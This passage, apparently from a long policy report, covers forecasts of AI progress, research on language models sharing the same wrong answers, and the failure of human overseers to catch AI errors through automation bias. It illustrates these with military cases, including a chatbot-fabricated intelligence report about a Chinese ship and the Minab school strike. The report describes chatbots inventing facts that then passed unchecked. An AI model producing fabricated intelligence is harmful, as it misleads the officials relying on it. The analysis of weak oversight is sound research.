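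In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

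The errors were largest in mathematics. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

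Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue reflects actual use more closely than test scores do, because customers pay for systems they find useful. But it doesn't measure how many decisions have been delegated, since a ministry may pay for a million document summaries while its officials still make every decision themselves.

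Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found smaller errors when it compared a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On a hacking test, the forecasters' estimate was 20 percentage points too low. Where forecasters missed by a wide margin, they underestimated progress, which agrees with Todd's findings.

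Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvements in AI were correct, and asks why economic growth and job losses have not followed. So far, then, forecasts have underestimated AI's capabilities but have been right to predict little economic change.

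Those economic forecasts may not hold for long. In April 2026, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reported on a survey of economists, technology workers and professional forecasters, who expected significant advances in AI by 2030. Under the fastest scenarios, they thought American growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War while fewer people worked. This would probably require companies to delegate far more to AI than they do now.

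People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that at most half could be correct, whatever the result. Wider ranges would have avoided this, and a forecast for 2050 should have a very wide one.

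Todd's results justify moving the surveys' capability dates earlier, but they are much weaker evidence about delegation. He tested forecasts over about 18 months, and 2050 is 24 years away. Most of his questions concerned test scores and revenue, which are easy to measure, and only the one about AI-assisted work is close to delegation. That forecast was also too low, but a single question is weak evidence of a pattern.

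### Why no sound probability exists for 2050

No published source gives a sound probability that AI decision-making will cause a systemic failure by 2050, and the numbers people quote are answers to other questions.

In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an average chance of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question was not tied to 2050, and it covered only outcomes much worse than systemic failure. A month-long failure of a payments system, for example, could cause great hardship but would be far less severe. Andrew Critch's estimate of a 40% chance of human extinction by 2050 has the right date, but it is one person's judgement and also concerns a far worse outcome.

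The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies added no further safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures can't be combined into one overall probability because the study did not cover how the risks were related.

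The relation between them makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If all 18 had the same cause and always happened together, the chance would be 10%. The expert answers are compatible with both results. Any estimate of the chance of systemic failure would have this problem several times over, because it would depend on how much institutions will delegate, how often their systems will err together, and whether staff will catch the errors in time.

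Forecasters could make progress by asking about smaller, verifiable events. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, which ask how an outcome would change under different decisions. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, by 2035, a software error will stop a country's benefit payments for more than a week, first if AI makes most of the decisions alone and then if officials still approve each one. A government would learn more about the risk of delegating from the difference between the two estimates than from a single probability for the whole world in 2050.

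## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Any estimate of the risk of systemic failure depends on how often different AI systems fail on the same cases, which researchers can measure on existing models. A government can use one supplier's model to check another's, but the second model adds little protection if both make the same mistakes.

### How researchers count shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Researchers therefore look only at the questions both models got wrong, and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models both fail on 30 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If they picked among the wrong options at random, they would match on about 10. If they match on 18, their agreement rate is 60%, compared with about 33% by chance.

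Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on 14,042 questions. For 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

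In a third test, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of résumés and job descriptions for fit. The researchers rated 450 of the same pairings and found that the models' ratings tended to differ from theirs in the same direction. This evidence is weaker, because one careless human rating would make all the models look wrong together.

Models can also agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia independently guess Sydney. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this when comparing 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular wrong answer, and counted only the agreement beyond what that attraction would produce. On a scale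 where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess ranged from about 0.09 for the least similar pairs to 0.17 for the most similar. Tempting answers therefore explain only part of the agreement.

The format of a test can also create false patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. A benefits office does not choose between lettered answers, so a correlation from a multiple-choice test may not apply to its decisions.

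### Why better models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. The models they tested are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

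Good models may share more errors because they get the easy questions right and are left with errors on questions that mislead everybody. But on a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.60. The small models were almost as accurate on the same questions, at 65%, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.29. Faults in the answer key could also contribute, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

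Using models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent in this test. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. A ministry that wants independent errors may therefore do better to add a weaker model than another company's best one, though the weaker model will make more errors.

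Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for useful differences between models before buying them. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the models' answers using a file-compression program. If two models arrange text in similar ways, their answers compress better together. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs that differed most on this measure shared about half as much excess error as the pairs that differed least. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors in this way. The relationship between the compression measure and shared errors is modest, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models by this method makes a group of them more reliable.

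### How many independent advisers three models are worth

The correlation between advisers' errors determines how much a government gains by averaging their advice. Suppose that N advisers are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of r. By the same arithmetic as for the hundred offices, the variance of their average error is one adviser's variance multiplied by [1 + (N−1)r]/N. If M advisers were fully independent, the multiplier would be 1/M. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

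effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)r]

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured r for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, estimated the probability of 568 events on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

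or about 1.2 independent advisers. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, but that is the most the formula allows at this correlation, however many models the user consults. By the same formula, the three newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested count as 1.4.

Suppose that a treasury, a central bank and a budget watchdog each forecast tax revenue with a typical error of £10 billion. If their errors were independent, the average of the three forecasts would have a typical error of £5.8 billion. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average would have a typical error of £9.2 billion, so adding the second and third forecasts would reduce the error by less than a tenth.

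Spiro's correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. By this definition, two forecasters who both say 50% for a series of coin tosses would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore comes from bad luck that any sensible forecaster would have shared. Spiro contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

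Some of the outcomes might also have been in the models' training data. When Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely, the correlation hardly changed.

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out a small one. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and were much more accurate than the models. Less experienced officials may be more likely to copy an AI forecast.

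### Why a vote among models often disappoints

An office that needs a yes or no can't average the advice of several models, so it may let them vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

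The vote fell short because the models made the same mistakes. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the models were weak, including one that scored only 57.7%, and a ministry would do better to choose its models more carefully, but weak models alone do not explain the result.

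Different AI models also make some of the same mistakes when they write code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among the programs improved results less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent, and no group beat the best single model. Groups of different models still did better than several programs from one model.

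Asking one model many times is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, an older model. On 77% of the results for a hard science test, the model gave the same answer at least four times in five, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

An office that uses several models can treat disagreement among them as a warning instead of settling it by a vote. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) recommends keeping each model's answer separate and examining the cases where they differ. In one of its tests, the best of three models got 78.8% right and a vote got 73.7%. At least one model was right 90.3% of the time, but a program trained to choose among the answers reached only 79.7%, so choosing well is difficult. Examining disagreements also misses every case where all the models agree on the wrong answer.

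Average correlations are a poor guide to how often that happens. Take four questions and two groups of three models:

| | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | Model C fails on | All fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| Second group | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | None |

In both groups, each model fails on two of the four questions, and any two models fail together on exactly one. Independent errors would produce the same overlap, so the correlation between each pair of models is zero. Yet all the models in the first group fail together on one of the four questions, while in the second group every question is answered correctly by at least one model.

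Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a little over 2%. Seventeen cases are few, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a faulty answer key could account for some of them. But a government that relied on pairwise correlations would underestimate how often all the models fail together, leaving no second model to catch the mistake.

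Models can also fail together because they all lack the same information, however they were trained. In the Colombian test, two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution that nobody had given the models. Buying different models would not supply the missing information, just as having separate officers could not help the benefit offices that shared one set of flight records.

### What happens to job applicants

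Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuited to the job.

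The result was different when the researchers fixed the number of jobs, with 60 applicants competing for one job at each of 30 firms. Half the applicants would miss out whichever models the firms used, but those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms, however, did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each AI company, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed the drawback that their errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

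Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about a fixed number of jobs, and they also defend shared algorithms more broadly. Critics worry that a shared algorithm gives people less chance to improve their prospects, or is easier to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that applicants can also game algorithms when each firm has its own. A shared system may also be easier to inspect, because an auditor can trace outcomes to one ranking instead of many.

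They give more weight to the objection that a shared system wastes information. Their answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many others, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations, firms that shared an ensemble hired better people than firms with separate algorithms, which did better than firms that shared one ordinary algorithm.

The objection they find most compelling is about learning. If a shared system gives a good candidate a low score after an unlucky start, nobody hires that person, and the system never gets the data that would correct its mistake. Separate systems give the candidate several chances. In their hiring simulation, an ensemble did about as well on this measure, but they admit that building one may be impractical because somebody has to pay for its separate data and models.

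The simulations also assumed that the separate algorithms made independent errors. Real models' errors are correlated, so an ensemble of them would recover much less. This correlation also weakens the case against using a single supplier. If three companies' models provide only as much diversity as 1.4 independent ones, a government that replaces all three with the best one loses little diversity. But it would still create a single point of failure, as would an ensemble that runs as one piece of software.

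### From hiring to war and public finance

The defence based on a fixed number of jobs works because rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another. Some public services are similar. If a city has 500 flats to allocate, 500 households will get one whether its districts use one algorithm or ten. But wrongly refusing a family child benefit does not free a place for anyone else, so shared errors can increase the total number of people who go without.

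Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending, reasoning that lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. This assumption is reasonable in ordinary times, but in a panic lenders may keep their cash, which shrinks the total. A fixed total also does little to help a government that needs to borrow. If most investors' models classify its bonds as unsafe in the same week, the investors can buy another country's bonds and lose nothing, while the government may be unable to pay its staff.

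Revenue forecasts and missile warnings do not ration anything. They are valuable because they give a decision-maker more than one view of the same facts, and correlated errors take that benefit away. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking would exclude more people where nothing stops everyone from choosing the same winner, as with film awards, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

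Competition also protects hiring from shared mistakes, because a firm that chooses differently can profit from good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooked. Governments can't count on that incentive. A second missile-warning station earns nothing by using an unusual model, so its government would have to create a reason to do so, for example by rewarding a team for finding cases that the main system gets wrong.

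In war, an enemy has good reason to search for shared weaknesses. If a camouflage pattern fools one army's model, the enemy may try it on that army's allies, and it will work more often if their models make the same mistakes. Models on opposing sides can also share errors. Spiro's three models all overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If both sides' models overestimated the chance of an attack by 12 points, a true chance of 15% would look like 27% to each leader, which is above the 25% at which the leader in the earlier example struck first. Spiro's questions were not about surprise attacks, so the 12-point error is only illustrative.

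### Human institutions share mistakes too

In the Dutch childcare affair, officials and judges made the same mistake by following the same rule. Shared prejudices can also lead people to make the same mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, so an applicant who meets ten managers may face the same prejudice from each of them.

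Armies train their officers to think alike so that units can work together from a shared doctrine without long explanations. In 1973, most of Israel's military intelligence staff believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles. They read its preparations as an exercise, and the attack that October surprised them. A junior officer had warned that the exercise might be a cover, but his superior did not pass the warning on. A human institution will often contain someone who disagrees, even if it ignores that person, but copies of one AI model given the same files and instructions are much less likely to produce a dissenter.

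Under the effective-number formula, a hundred human forecasters with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, the range Spiro gives, are equivalent to between three and nine independent ones. A hundred models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3. Replacing the people with models would therefore lose a good deal of independence, but far less than a drop from a hundred independent forecasters to one.

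People and models together may fail less often than either alone. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 people and four models real and AI-generated photographs of the kind that appear in small legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with the people's errors. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the best image generators. People were right 65% of the time overall and did no better than chance on images from the two best generators. A court that used both people and models would have more independent evidence, though both could still miss a good fake.

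Medicine gives reasons to expect people and language models to make some different mistakes and some of the same ones. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), doctors make more errors when they are exhausted and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Language models invent facts, and can change their answers when the same information arrives in a different order. But they learn from doctors' writing and may pick up bad habits from it. Spiro found a hint of this in forecasting, where people before ChatGPT's release tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models did. The comparison covered only five areas.

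*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that hospitals test clinicians and models on the same cases. A benefits ministry could do this with old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and count how often an officer and each model got the same claim wrong. It would need many claims, since Chen's estimate of how often every model failed had a wide margin of error even with 330 problems. A missile-warning service has almost no real attacks to test on, so it would have to rely on simulated ones. If the simulations were designed with the same assumptions as the models, they could leave out the attacks that the models would fail to detect.

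## Whether human overseers catch AI errors

In Tan and colleagues' test with photographs, people and AI models made largely different mistakes, so a person might be a better check on an AI system than a second AI system would be. But the person can lose this advantage by seeing the AI's answer before deciding. For example, an officer reads the payslips and letters in a file differently if the AI has already marked it "claimant has left the country".

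### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice. For example, if software wrongly reports that a claimant has moved abroad, an officer may stop the payment despite a recent British payslip in the file. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If the software does not flag a forged payslip, the officer may never look at it closely.

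Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. The bail judges who made worse decisions by overriding an algorithm may have shown it, or they may simply have been too sure of themselves. Correcting one fault does not have to cause the other because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, an officer who knew exactly how reliable the software was would show neither.

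Human overseers can become worse at catching errors as software becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row has learned that checking rarely finds a mistake, and has had little practice at recognising one. The few errors that remain may also be the most misleading.

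How much this matters depends on a simple product:

wrong decisions that take effect = recommendations × system's error rate × share of errors the overseer misses

Suppose a benefit office receives 1,000 recommendations a week and 10% are wrong. An alert overseer misses a fifth of those 100 errors, so 20 take effect. The office then buys software that is wrong only 1% of the time. With only one error in every hundred files, the overseer pays less attention and misses four-fifths of them. Only 8 wrong decisions now take effect each week, so claimants are better off, but the overseer catches only 2 errors.

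Then a faulty update makes the software wrong 30% of the time. In the first week, the inattentive overseer lets 240 errors through, whereas the alert one would have let through 60. The software's greater accuracy has reduced everyday harm but weakened the office's protection against a correlated failure.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

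Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds, a teammate then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether the opinion was right, and whether the teammate had gone through extensive testing or was still being tested.

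The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadet estimate is imprecise, with a range of 4.4% to 12.1%, because cadets made this mistake only 20 times.

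The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% of the time after advice from one still in testing. For the public, the figures were almost the same, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust matched the machine's reliability more closely.

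The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap between the groups, but their experiment could not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52%, about what they would get by guessing between two answers, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

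Both groups apparently rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. Because the AI was right in only about half the trials, the figures would mean that people ignored roughly nine in ten of its correct answers. The number of trials is also close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If the count includes all of those rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

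The short time limits make this test more like combat than an ordinary survey is. But participants judged only ten aircraft, and the AI was wrong about half the time. They had no chance to get used to a system that was nearly always right, so the results cannot show how well cadets would catch one error in a thousand. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the AI's, so they could compare the two. A staff officer who receives a list of proposed targets has no earlier answer to compare it with.

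### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested people with more direct experience of military service. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI military targeting system, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

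*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The researchers interpreted this as algorithm aversion, where many critics of military AI would have expected automation bias. The difference was clearest when a strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the basis for each recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but calls this a single study with clear limitations.

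The result is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes, but much weaker evidence that they catch its errors. Suppose a commander receives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. A commander who distrusts the machine and rejects 30 at random will, on average, stop three wrong strikes and 27 justified ones. Another commander checks each target and rejects exactly the ten wrong ones. The first approves fewer strikes and looks more cautious, but lets seven wrong strikes go ahead. Researchers can tell the two apart only by counting how often people reject the recommendations that are wrong, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft.

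More detail can help people accept a sound recommendation that they would otherwise have distrusted. But if the detail comes from the same mistaken source as the recommendation, it may make a wrong strike look better supported.

Experiments like these also leave out much of what wears overseers down. A survey that gives people time to think can show how they judge a recommendation after considering it, but not whether they would consider it properly at the end of a night shift, with forty more targets waiting and a commander asking why the list is late. Participants also know that nobody will die. In a real campaign, knowing that lives are at stake might make overseers more careful, while anger or exhaustion might make them less so.

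Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. A human team might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could propose 50 a day. Armies have often held back partly because they ran out of targets, so even a system that made no mistakes could lead to far more destruction. At 50 targets a day, or 18,250 a year, the same number of reviewers would also have less than a hundredth of the time to check each one.

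### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed that September that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified what was on board. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's story, four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly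 before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced the report.

People caught this error, but only after others had missed it. The analyst was the first person who could have questioned the chatbot's answer, but used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report and sent it on. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. West Point cadets adjusted their trust when they knew how well tested their adviser was, but readers of the analyst's report had no reason to suspect that it contained a chatbot's answer.

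The officials who caught the mistake had some advantages. They were dealing with one ship, the possible consequences were serious enough to justify a second look, and they could check the original intelligence. They may also have been lucky. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that American agencies use different tools under different safety standards and have no common standard for verifying the tools' output.

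The account relies on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence answered CNN's questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. A near miss also becomes known only if somebody notices it. CNN was told that chatbots in the intelligence agencies had made up other information, and catching one error does not show how many of the others people caught.

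### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 people killed, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, and Iranian state media reported 168. Among earlier American reports, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. The counts of 156 and 157 are probably the most accurate because they are based on identified victims.

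The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But The Intercept reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found that American forces carried out the attack. Weapons experts also identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

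The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. An American analyst noticed the change of use as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who prepared the targets never learned of it, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this was because the analyst recorded the change in 2019 with a tool not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database.

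The role of AI is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, trusted the Maven targeting software too much. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that these staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have processed the database correctly while its users relied on a check that it did not perform. Palantir has since added such a check, and Zee News reports that the check has already found some anomalies.

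If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as reassurance. Neither military experiment measured that kind of error. The cadets always had an AI output they could disagree with, whereas Central Command staff would have had to notice that something was missing.

Several people could have caught the error. The Pentagon once had specialists in civilian harm who might have asked what the building was used for, but Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site, and the rules did not require them to. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

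The reviewers who looked at the target were confident that it was a military site because the database listed it as one. Having another lawyer or commander read the same entry would have added little protection. A recent photograph would have helped much more, since commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted buildings.

People working without AI could have bombed the school too, since the database was wrong whether or not Maven used it. A slower process would have given them more time to look at a photograph, but they still might not have looked. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure came from haste, staff cuts, old data or misplaced trust in software. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a conclusion the White House rejects.

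### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli military system used in Gaza, centres on how long officers spent reviewing each target. In April 2024 the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

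The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said its analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think it likely that the reported review times of seconds were wrong and that the results reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike.

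If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Confirming that a target was a man would catch the error if the system had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a fighter's name or had bought a fighter's old telephone. Spending ten minutes on the same question would not catch those errors either.

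If Kahn and colleagues are right, the commander's decision to accept the system's error rate mattered more than any later review. A commander who accepts a system with a 10% error rate accepts in advance that some targets will be wrong. An officer who then approves a doubtful target is following the commander's standard, and a longer review would change little unless the officer could apply a stricter one. The army has not published how many recommendations its officers rejected or how many approved targets later proved to be mistakes, so outsiders cannot calculate how many errors the reviews caught.

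The officers' accounts are hard to reconcile with the aversion that *Black Box Warfare* found in the same armed forces. A reader commenting on Schneier's post wondered whether the personnel behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them. The experiment also lacked the demand for targets that the officers described. Soldiers may distrust AI when researchers ask them to assess one strike, but still approve its suggestions quickly when their commanders want hundreds.

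### Iran Air 655 and the misread screen

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But Aegis only displayed this data for the crew to interpret and did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. One sailor linked the airliner to a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Others told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, so they had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft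 was climbing or descending.

The inquiry blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. It concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The case supports the argument that machines can be more reliable than frightened people. It is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew misread the system's data rather than knowingly overruling it.

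Two people came close to catching the error. An officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged it no threat. But the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. He had the authority to fire, and neither of them could stop him.

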